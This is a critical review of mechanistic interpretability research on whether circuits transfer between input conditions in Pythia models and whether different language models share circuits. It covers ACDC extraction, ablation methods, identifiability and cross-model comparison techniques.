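In Pythia-160m, the core alone is right on 61.8% of prompts. The added edges raise accuracy by 30.4 points on their own condition and by 28.2 points on the others, so transfer efficiency is 0.282/0.304, or about 0.93. Adding the same number of random edges raises accuracy by only 2.8 points.

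| Model | Core alone | Gain on own condition | Gain on others | Difference | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 29.5% | 12.2 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 61.8% | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.2 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 51.4% | 45.0 | 43.4 | 1.6 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 41.7% | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.8 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 12.4% | 75.6 | 73.3 | 2.3 | 97% |

Transfer efficiency is higher in the larger models because the total gain grows while the difference between the two gains stays at about two points. The higher ratio is therefore not evidence that the edges become more general with scale.

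Makou and colleagues define condition-specific edges as those found in only one of the five conditions, but the edges they added also seem to include ones that two, three or four conditions share. In every model, the core's published accuracy plus the gain on the added edges' own condition equals the full circuit's accuracy to within 0.1 points (61.8 + 30.4 = 92.2 in Pythia-160m), which suggests that they added every edge outside the core.

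If so, high transfer is less surprising, because an edge shared by four conditions should help in all four. The conclusion that the conditions lack separate mechanisms may still be correct. Makou and colleagues report elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing to accuracy, so these edges are unlikely to contain an important mechanism.

### What most conditions share

In Pythia-1.4b, the universal core (the edges found in all five conditions) is right on 12.4% of prompts, compared with 87.9% for full circuits. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the gap between the core and full circuits in every model above 70 million parameters.

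Extraction noise can explain why the stricter core does so badly. Suppose ACDC has a 90% chance of finding a necessary edge in each condition. The edge will appear in all five circuits only 59% of the time, but in at least three of them 99% of the time. A core that requires all five will therefore lose many edges that every condition needs.

The core also contains the heads one would expect for copying. In all five models, previous-token heads are overrepresented in the core. In Pythia-1.4b, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the token to be copied.

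One set of edges is therefore enough to copy words from every frequency band, although the intact model may also use others.

### Why source-level evaluation hides the differences

All the accuracies so far come from edge-level evaluation. Source-level evaluation also keeps the unselected outgoing edges of the circuit's components. A head in the first layer of Pythia-1.4b has 392 outgoing edges, one to each of the 17 components in each of the 23 later layers and one to the final output. If a circuit contains just one of these edges, source-level evaluation keeps all 392.

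The universal core's accuracy was higher at source level than at edge level, by 0.22 in Pythia-70m (0.51 against 0.30) and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b (0.97 against 0.12). At source level, the incomplete core in Pythia-1.4b appears to outperform the full circuit, which scores 0.88 at edge level.

The inflation of up to 0.85 applies to this core, not to complete circuits. In the four larger models, complete circuits have edge-level accuracies between 0.88 and 0.96, so source-level evaluation could raise them by at most 0.12.

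Source-level evaluation is reasonable for testing which components are sufficient, but poor for comparing edges. Two circuits that select different edges from the same components become identical under this evaluation, so they would transfer perfectly even if those edges did different things.

### Swapping activations between conditions

Makou and colleagues also tested the full models with interchange interventions. They ran a model on a prompt from one frequency band and stored its residual stream at the last token. They then ran it on a prompt from another band, replaced the residual stream at one layer with the stored one, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. The models above 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time at the best layer. The success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

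This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best layer comes so late. In Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, it is the last layer, so the model computes its answer from the swapped vector alone, and the swap must succeed whenever the model would have answered the first prompt correctly. In Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b, two layers follow it. The experiment shows that those two layers can read an answer from either band, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers computed the answer in the same way.

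Word frequency does affect the earlier layers. The logit lens applies a model's output step to the residual stream at each layer to show which token the model would predict there. Using this method, Makou and colleagues found that predictions settle later for low-frequency words than for very common ones in all five models, by about 0.4 layers in Pythia-70m and seven layers in Pythia-1.4b. A version of the lens calibrated for each layer also showed a delay in every model. The cause is unknown. The same mechanism might take longer for rare words, but the delay is still a real difference in processing that the transfer test does not detect.

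### Would the test detect separate mechanisms?

High transfer would mean little if the test always produced it. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated which rule applied. Under the first rule, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the context and look up the given token in a table memorised during training.

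Seven models learned both rules. Before extracting circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules used different parts of the network. In one model, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers reduced copying accuracy from 100% to 0% but left accuracy on the memorised rule at 100%. Ablating the MLP blocks in those layers reduced accuracy on the memorised rule to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six models passed this check. The researchers excluded the seventh because its memorised rule also relied on attention.

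Average transfer efficiency between the two rules was −0.06, so edges for one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other. Circuits scored 58% on the other rule, where guessing would give 50%. Repeated extractions for the same rule transferred almost perfectly. All six models met criteria the researchers had set in advance, including a transfer efficiency below 0.5.

The control shows that the procedure does not find high transfer for every pair of mechanisms. But it is an easy case, because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks, and the models are tiny. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share most of their components and differ in only a few heads. Makou and colleagues estimate that their test has an 80% chance of detecting own-condition advantages of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The calculation treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent,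 although they come from only three draws, so the true sensitivity is probably lower.

### Subject-verb agreement

The agreement study gave similar results. For nouns matched in length, transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy, averaged within each model. In the permutation test, only Pythia-410m had a significant own-condition advantage.

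This replication is a less demanding test than the copying study because there was little structural difference between conditions to explain. In four of the five models, circuits for different frequency bands were only slightly less similar than repeated extractions for the same band, and in Pythia-410m they were more similar. The team also did not repeat the interchange interventions or the source-level comparison on this task.

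### The advantage that remains

On the copying task, adding edges from one condition always helped that condition slightly more than the others. Makou and colleagues argue that this advantage is an artefact of resample ablation, because it disappears when they replace the removed activations with zeros. The table gives the gains in percentage points, first on the edges' own condition and then on the others.

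| Model | Resample ablation | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 12.2 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 | 11.5 / 9.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 30.4 / 28.2 | 12.7 / 12.7 | 40.1 / 38.6 |
| Pythia-410m | 45.0 / 43.4 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 36.1 / 29.3 |
| Pythia-1b | 51.3 / 48.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 42.7 / 35.8 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 75.6 / 73.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 |

With zero ablation, the three larger models get fewer than 1% of prompts right, which leaves almost nothing to compare. In Pythia-70m, adding the edges lowers accuracy on every condition. Only Pythia-160m provides a usable test, and the advantage does disappear there.

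The results under mean ablation do not support the artefact explanation, because the estimated advantage grows in the three larger models, although it is no longer significant. The gains in those models are measured from a baseline near zero, since the core alone is right on at most 0.5% of prompts. When Makou and colleagues added a sixth condition with the rarest words, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three draws in every model. Those words were not matched for length, but such a consistent advantage is hard to dismiss as noise.

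The advantage is probably real. It doesn't seem to come from the particular words in a draw, because circuits do about as well on prompts from another draw of the same band. Frequency may only slightly change how much each edge matters, which would explain a two-point advantage better than two distinct mechanisms would.

A more serious objection is that ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions in the prompt at once. Suppose an edge is necessary at the third repeated token for rare words and at the fifth for common words. Both circuits then contain the edge at every position, so they transfer perfectly even though the model uses the edge at different positions for rare and common words.

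Makou and colleagues reply that their clean and corrupted prompts differ at only five positions, which limits where an ablation can have a direct effect. They also found that changing the frequency band shifted only one or two percentage points of a shared edge's importance between positions, beyond the variation between draws. This makes a large hidden difference less likely, but no one has tested transfer with circuits that select edges separately at each position. Components can also carry different information over the same edge. Using ACC++, for example, Franco and colleagues found that a name mover can receive different signals in different prompt templates.

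It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond ACDC and Pythia. To check the method, Makou and colleagues extracted circuits with EAP-IG at ten sizes, and the own-condition advantage never exceeded 4.6 points. The EAP-IG circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as the ACDC circuits to reach half of the full model's accuracy, and at that size the advantage was 0.8 to 4.6 points in all five models. This agrees with the ACDC results, but larger circuits also share more edges, which makes transfer easier. All the pretrained models in the study come from the Pythia family.

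### When accuracy differs too

Differences between circuits sometimes come with differences in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, dividing problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand. For each type, Sun ranked all the edges by importance, then compared the rankings across types. Types whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or more formed roughly five groups, and problems with a longer first number fell mostly into a different group from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 points in some cases.

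Sun concludes that the model does not fully apply the rule that a + b = b + a. The gap in accuracy is good evidence for this, regardless of the circuits. The rankings are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because a single mechanism could rely more on some edges when a problem is harder. When Sun lowered the threshold to 0.4, all 64 types formed one group. A transfer test would help. If a circuit for problems with a longer first number did as well on the reversed problems as the circuit found for those problems, the model would probably be using one mechanism that works less reliably in one order.

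### Similar circuits for different tasks

Conversely, similar circuits need not compute the same thing. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its prompts.

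They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared how much accuracy on a task fell when they set the activations of that task's circuit to zero with how much it fell when they did the same to the other tasks' circuits. The table gives the results for EAP-IG.

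| Unit | Median reuse within a task | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Components recur from prompt to prompt, but they are not specific to the task. Few neurons recur. In Llama-3.2-3B, a single prompt's circuit has about 23,000 neurons, of which about 900 (3.9%) recur. Those neurons matter much more for their own task than for other tasks.

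Part of the overlap between component circuits follows from the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so a circuit with 10% of these components has 23. EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. If two of these circuits each contain 22 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 18, so their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.64 for any pair of tasks. Removing that many blocks could also ruin performance on every task, which would make the circuits look unspecific even if each block did something different for each task.

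The study's second extraction method, relevance patching, included fewer MLP blocks in its circuits. With that method, ablating a task's own component circuit reduced performance by an extra 5.4 points, still far less than the 26.8 points for neurons. The contrast between components and neurons therefore does not depend on EAP-IG. But the choice of method changed the component circuits more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

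Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that only one of them used. Ablating the components exclusive to one task usually hurt the other tasks about as much as it hurt that task. Addition was the exception. Ablating its exclusive components reduced its accuracy by 95%, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

These results limit what we can conclude from the copying study. Its edges connect whole heads and MLP blocks, so rare and common words could use the same edges but activate different neurons. Makou and colleagues cite earlier research that found neurons for rare words scattered through shared MLP blocks. The transfer test rules out large differences in which connections the model needs, but not differences inside the components.

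### Why several circuits can be equally valid

Even perfect measurements might not single out one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a behaviour has a unique explanation. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. They used networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

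One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that gave the right answer on every test input. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

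Redundancy makes such numbers possible. Suppose a computation has three steps, and at each step either of two neurons is enough. A circuit can include the first neuron, the second or both, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 circuits work. Eight of them are minimal, with one neuron per step, and circuit size gives no reason to prefer any of the eight. The count of 85 also includes circuits with unnecessary parts, so it overstates the number of distinct explanations. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

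The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The results show that a circuit can score perfectly on the usual tests without being unique, but the numbers do not carry over to language models because none of these networks is a transformer.

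This helps explain the results for Pythia. If several sets of edges can copy a word, ACDC may return any of them, and all of them will transfer well. Makou and colleagues think they have good evidence for two sources of variation: extraction is noisy, and several different circuits are adequate. They are less sure about a third, that the model contains independent pathways that can each perform the whole task.

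Their ablation results suggest that the model doesn't contain separate, complete pathways for copying. Removing a circuit's edges and leaving all others intact reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to 0.44% for the other six. If a second complete pathway existed outside the circuit, the model should still have copied successfully. The alternatives therefore probably share essential parts, such as the main copying heads, and differ in the connections around them.

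Two incompatible circuits can both pass every test of accuracy. Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may not need a unique explanation. A claim that the model uses one mechanism and not another needs more support than these tests provide.

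## When do two different models share a circuit?

Checking whether two circuits contain the same edges works within one model but is meaningless between separately trained models, because head numbers are arbitrary. Researchers therefore have to define what counts as the same circuit before they compare models, and the same two models can share a circuit under one definition but not under another.

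### Why numbers don't match

A transformer layer adds the outputs of its heads together, so swapping two heads and their weights doesn't change what the model computes. A layer with 12 heads has about 479 million equivalent orderings, and training doesn't favor any of them. Suppose we copy a model, shuffle the heads in every layer of the copy, and find the same circuit in both models, with one head in each of 12 layers. On average, only one of the 12 heads keeps its number. If we match heads by number, the Jaccard similarity of the two circuits is then about 1/23, or 0.04, even though both models do the same computation.

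Models of different sizes have different numbers of components. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, counted 528 attention heads and MLP blocks in the 1B Llama-3 model, 700 in the 3B model and 1,056 in the 8B model. Any one-to-one matching between the 1B and 3B models would leave at least 172 of the 3B model's components unmatched.

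Shao and colleagues tried to learn the correspondence instead. They gave each component of the 1B model an importance score for a task, then multiplied these scores by a 528 × 700 matrix to predict scores for the 3B model. During training, each predicted score set how far a component's activation moved from its corrupted value towards its clean one. They adjusted the matrix to keep the 3B model's output close to normal while restoring as few components as possible.

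On tasks left out of training, the predicted circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.44 across circuit sizes. Circuits found directly in the 3B model scored 0.38. An untrained matrix and a simple rule that paired layers by relative depth both scored 0.25.

Most of the left-out tasks had a close relative in the training set, however. The matrix for addition, for example, was trained on subtraction. For indirect object identification, which had no such relative, the predicted circuit scored 0.31, compared with 0.28 when the researchers shuffled the small model's scores. The direct circuits were also a weak reference in the 3B model. On one multiple-choice task, they scored 0.47 in the 3B model but 1.02 in the 8B model, where the best predicted circuit scored 0.51. Because the matrix is trained on the larger model, a high score shows that a useful mapping exists, but not that both models run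 the same algorithm.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott proposes five axes along which components of two models can correspond. The claims in the table are paraphrased from the paper.

| Axis | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Every model tested has heads that perform function X |
| Developmental | In every model, these heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | In every model, these heads are halfway through the layers |
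| Relational | In every model, these heads are in the layer right after heads that perform function Y |
| Configurational | In every model, these heads occupy the same region of weight space |

Induction heads do well on the first four axes. They exist in models of many sizes, form at similar times and similar relative depths, and work with previous-token heads. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott knows of no study that has tested the fifth. Models can also match on one axis and differ on another. In the Pythia seeds, for example, previous-token heads formed at about the same time but in different layers.

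Trott considers function the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary axis. But researchers can test function in several ways, such as checking whether a head behaves as defined or whether removing it has the same effect in both models.

Whether two models appear to share a circuit can depend on the test, as Xu's results for indirect objects show. The most selective name mover attends to the correct name about 20 times as strongly as to the repeated one in Pythia 1B, and about 8 times as strongly in OLMoE, so judging by attention, both models have name movers. But ablating the top five lowers OLMoE's accuracy by 18 points and raises Pythia's by 7, so in this test only OLMoE depends on them. Removing Pythia's S-inhibition heads lowers its accuracy by 33 points, and removing its name movers as well lowers it by 53 and makes the model prefer the wrong name on average. Pythia's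 name movers therefore seem to contribute once the S-inhibition heads are gone.

The conclusion can also depend on whether we measure accuracy or margin. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changes its accuracy but reduces the correct name's margin from 3.95 logits to 0.95.

### From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) was an early attempt to carry a circuit analysis over to a second model. Other researchers had described a circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, and this paper looked for it in GPT-2 Medium. It used path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another with its value from a second prompt and blocks the effect from spreading by other routes. The search started with the attention heads that affect the output directly, then moved to the heads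 that affect those, and so on.

They found every type of component from the smaller model in the larger one, connected in the same way. In Trott's terms, the two circuits match on the functional and relational axes.

The two models differ in their copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of whatever token they attend to. In GPT-2 Small, these heads attend to all the names, so they lower the correct name's score too. In GPT-2 Medium, the one active head of this type attends only to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and it contributes more to the correct name's lead than any other head. The heads perform the same operation in both models but affect the task differently, so whether the models share this component depends on whether it is defined by its operation or by its effect on the task.

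The study's best-known figure, a 78% overlap, is between two tasks in the same model, not between two models. In GPT-2 Medium, 25 of 32 important heads were common to identifying indirect objects and naming the colour of an object in a list.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. They call a high-level description of an algorithm an interpretation, and define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The definition compares sets of networks because, as Méloux and colleagues showed, one algorithm can fit many circuits and one circuit can fit many algorithms.

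Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample by altering parts of a model that the task doesn't depend on. Their procedure, Congruity, has five steps:

1. Take two variants of model A and two of model B.
2. Run all four on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Measure the distance between two variants by how poorly a linear map predicts the activations of each from those of the other.
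4. Score 1 if the first variant of A is at least as close to the other variant of A as to a variant of B, and 0 if not. Do the same starting from B, and add the two scores.
5. Repeat many times, take the average sum *s*, and calculate 1 − |s − 1|.

If the variants of A and B are indistinguishable, each comparison is a coin toss, so *s* and congruity are both about 1. If a variant is always closer to its own model's variants than to the other model's, *s* is 2 and congruity is 0. If this happens 90% of the time in both directions, *s* is 1.8 and congruity is 0.2.

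A high score can be misleading, though. Suppose the variants of A are almost identical and those of B are scattered widely around them. Starting from A, the score is always 1. Starting from B, it is always 0, because B's variants are closer to A's than to each other. The average sum is 1 and so is the congruity, even though the two sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two directions separately would expose this.

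Sun and Toneva's theory contains a related warning. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

d(A, B) ≤ κ_A + κ_B + r + c,

where *d* is the distance between the two interpretations, κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, *r* is the distance between the models' activations, and *c* covers differences in the models' outputs and the information lost by looking only at activations. If very different networks can implement each algorithm, κ is large, and even identical activations guarantee little.

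They first tested the procedure on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and compiled each into a transformer. They then trained 100 networks per algorithm, with two to six layers, constrained to preserve the algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Congruity therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

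A comparison on indirect objects covered GPT-2 Small and Medium and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model had ten variants, made by replacing the outputs of unused heads with their outputs on a prompt with the names swapped. The models formed two clusters. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. However, Pythia-160M was unusually close to GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 Small.

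The clusters are clear, but they may reflect something other than the algorithm. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training text, tokeniser and architecture, all of which could affect how well a linear map translates between their activations. The toy test doesn't rule this out, because all its networks learned the same task from the same kind of input. Its variants were also trained separately, whereas the variants of each language model share all their weights.

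In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared next-word prediction with part-of-speech identification within GPT-2 and found a congruity of 0.48. This is much higher than the congruity for a single task across two model families. The experiments used different activations, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the results suggest that congruity depends heavily on model identity.

It is also debatable whether the two families use different algorithms here. Sun and Toneva cite earlier circuit studies as evidence that they do, but Tigges and colleagues described Pythia's circuit with the same main types of head that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium, so the families share an algorithm at that level of description. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level at which their method compares models depends entirely on how the variants are made. A stronger test would include two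 models from one family that solve a task differently and two from different families that solve it the same way.

### A common set of features

Researchers can also avoid the numbering problem by describing both models with the same features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Training a separate dictionary for each model leaves the problem unsolved, because the entries of separate dictionaries have no prior correspondence (*What, Where, and How*, 2026). *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a single autoencoder that takes the activations of any of several models and reconstructs those of the others.

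Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended the idea from single layers to circuits in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026). Their Universal Circuits build on cross-layer transcoders, which replace MLP blocks with sparse features that read from one layer and can write to several later ones. They trained one set of these features on two large vision models at once, with an objective that favored using few features and preserving the models' outputs. For each image class, such as "rabbit", they pruned the features to a circuit in each model and checked which features the two circuits shared.

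The intersection typically had a few hundred features and achieved 89 to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. This is good evidence that the shared features are nearly sufficient, although the baseline is the full circuits, not the original models. Hundreds of other features were available in both models, but each was kept in only one model's circuit. Two models can therefore represent the same concept while only one relies on it to recognise a class. Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the receiving model.

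How much two models appear to share depends partly on the method. A jointly trained dictionary can save space by using one feature for two patterns that are similar but not the same. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains joint dictionaries on language models with different architectures, and modifies the method to better detect features exclusive to one model. A useful control for Universal Circuits would be to pair a trained model with a randomly weighted one and measure how much the two still appear to share.

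### Comparing numbers in six models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked whether models from different families compare numbers in the same way. They tested six models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Each model answered at least 98% of the prompts correctly. They paired each prompt with a corrupted version that swapped the two numbers, which reverses the correct answer.

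They patched each head's output from the clean prompt into the corrupted one and measured how much this closed the gap in the answer's score between the two prompts. They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to see where in the network "yes" and "no" prompts first form separate groups.

| Model | Layers | Layer of strongest head | Its effect | Next head's effect | First layer whose input separates the answers |
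|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 19 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 13 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 42 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 18 (partly) |

In all four Qwen models, the answers separate immediately after the layer with the strongest head, about two thirds of the way through the network. In Llama and Gemma, they separate before the layer with the strongest head, a little over 40% of the way through. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a few heads create the signal in Qwen, while in Llama and Gemma it emerges earlier and is spread over many components.

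The difference in timing is clear, but principal component analysis shows only the largest sources of variation, so the Qwen models could already contain the answer at an earlier layer in a less prominent direction. A probe trained to find the answer would be a better test.

The evidence that Llama's circuit is more distributed is weak. Llama's strongest head has a larger effect than Qwen2.5-7B's and stands out more from its second-strongest. Bhardia and colleagues ran path patching on Qwen2.5-7B but not on Llama, because they judged Llama to have no clearly dominant heads. That description fits Gemma better, since its top three heads have nearly equal effects.

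The four Qwen circuits are also less uniform than the paper suggests. They match well on position but much less on the relations between heads. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B, one earlier head feeds both of the main heads, with effects between 0.10 and 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest listed connection into the main head comes from the first layer and has an effect of 0.04. In Qwen3-4B, no listed connection has an effect above 0.02.

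Even the clear difference in timing can't be attributed to family. Llama and Gemma are the only models from outside the Qwen family, but they are also the two largest and the only two labelled as instruction-tuned, so family, size and instruction tuning each fit the data equally well. If two of the six models separated the answers early for some unrelated reason, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that they were these two. Size seems the least likely explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B is nearly as large as the Llama model and behaves like the smaller Qwen models.

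Tokenisation may matter for Llama, which splits a four-digit number into two tokens. The first token can hold three digits, which is enough to settle most comparisons. Tokenisation can't explain the result for Gemma, which uses one token per digit, as Qwen does.

One Llama and one Gemma model are also too few to show whether either is typical of its family. Adding their base versions would separate the effects of family and instruction tuning, and adding smaller models from both families would separate the effects of family and size. The two families would still differ in several ways at once, as Pythia and Qwen2.5 did.
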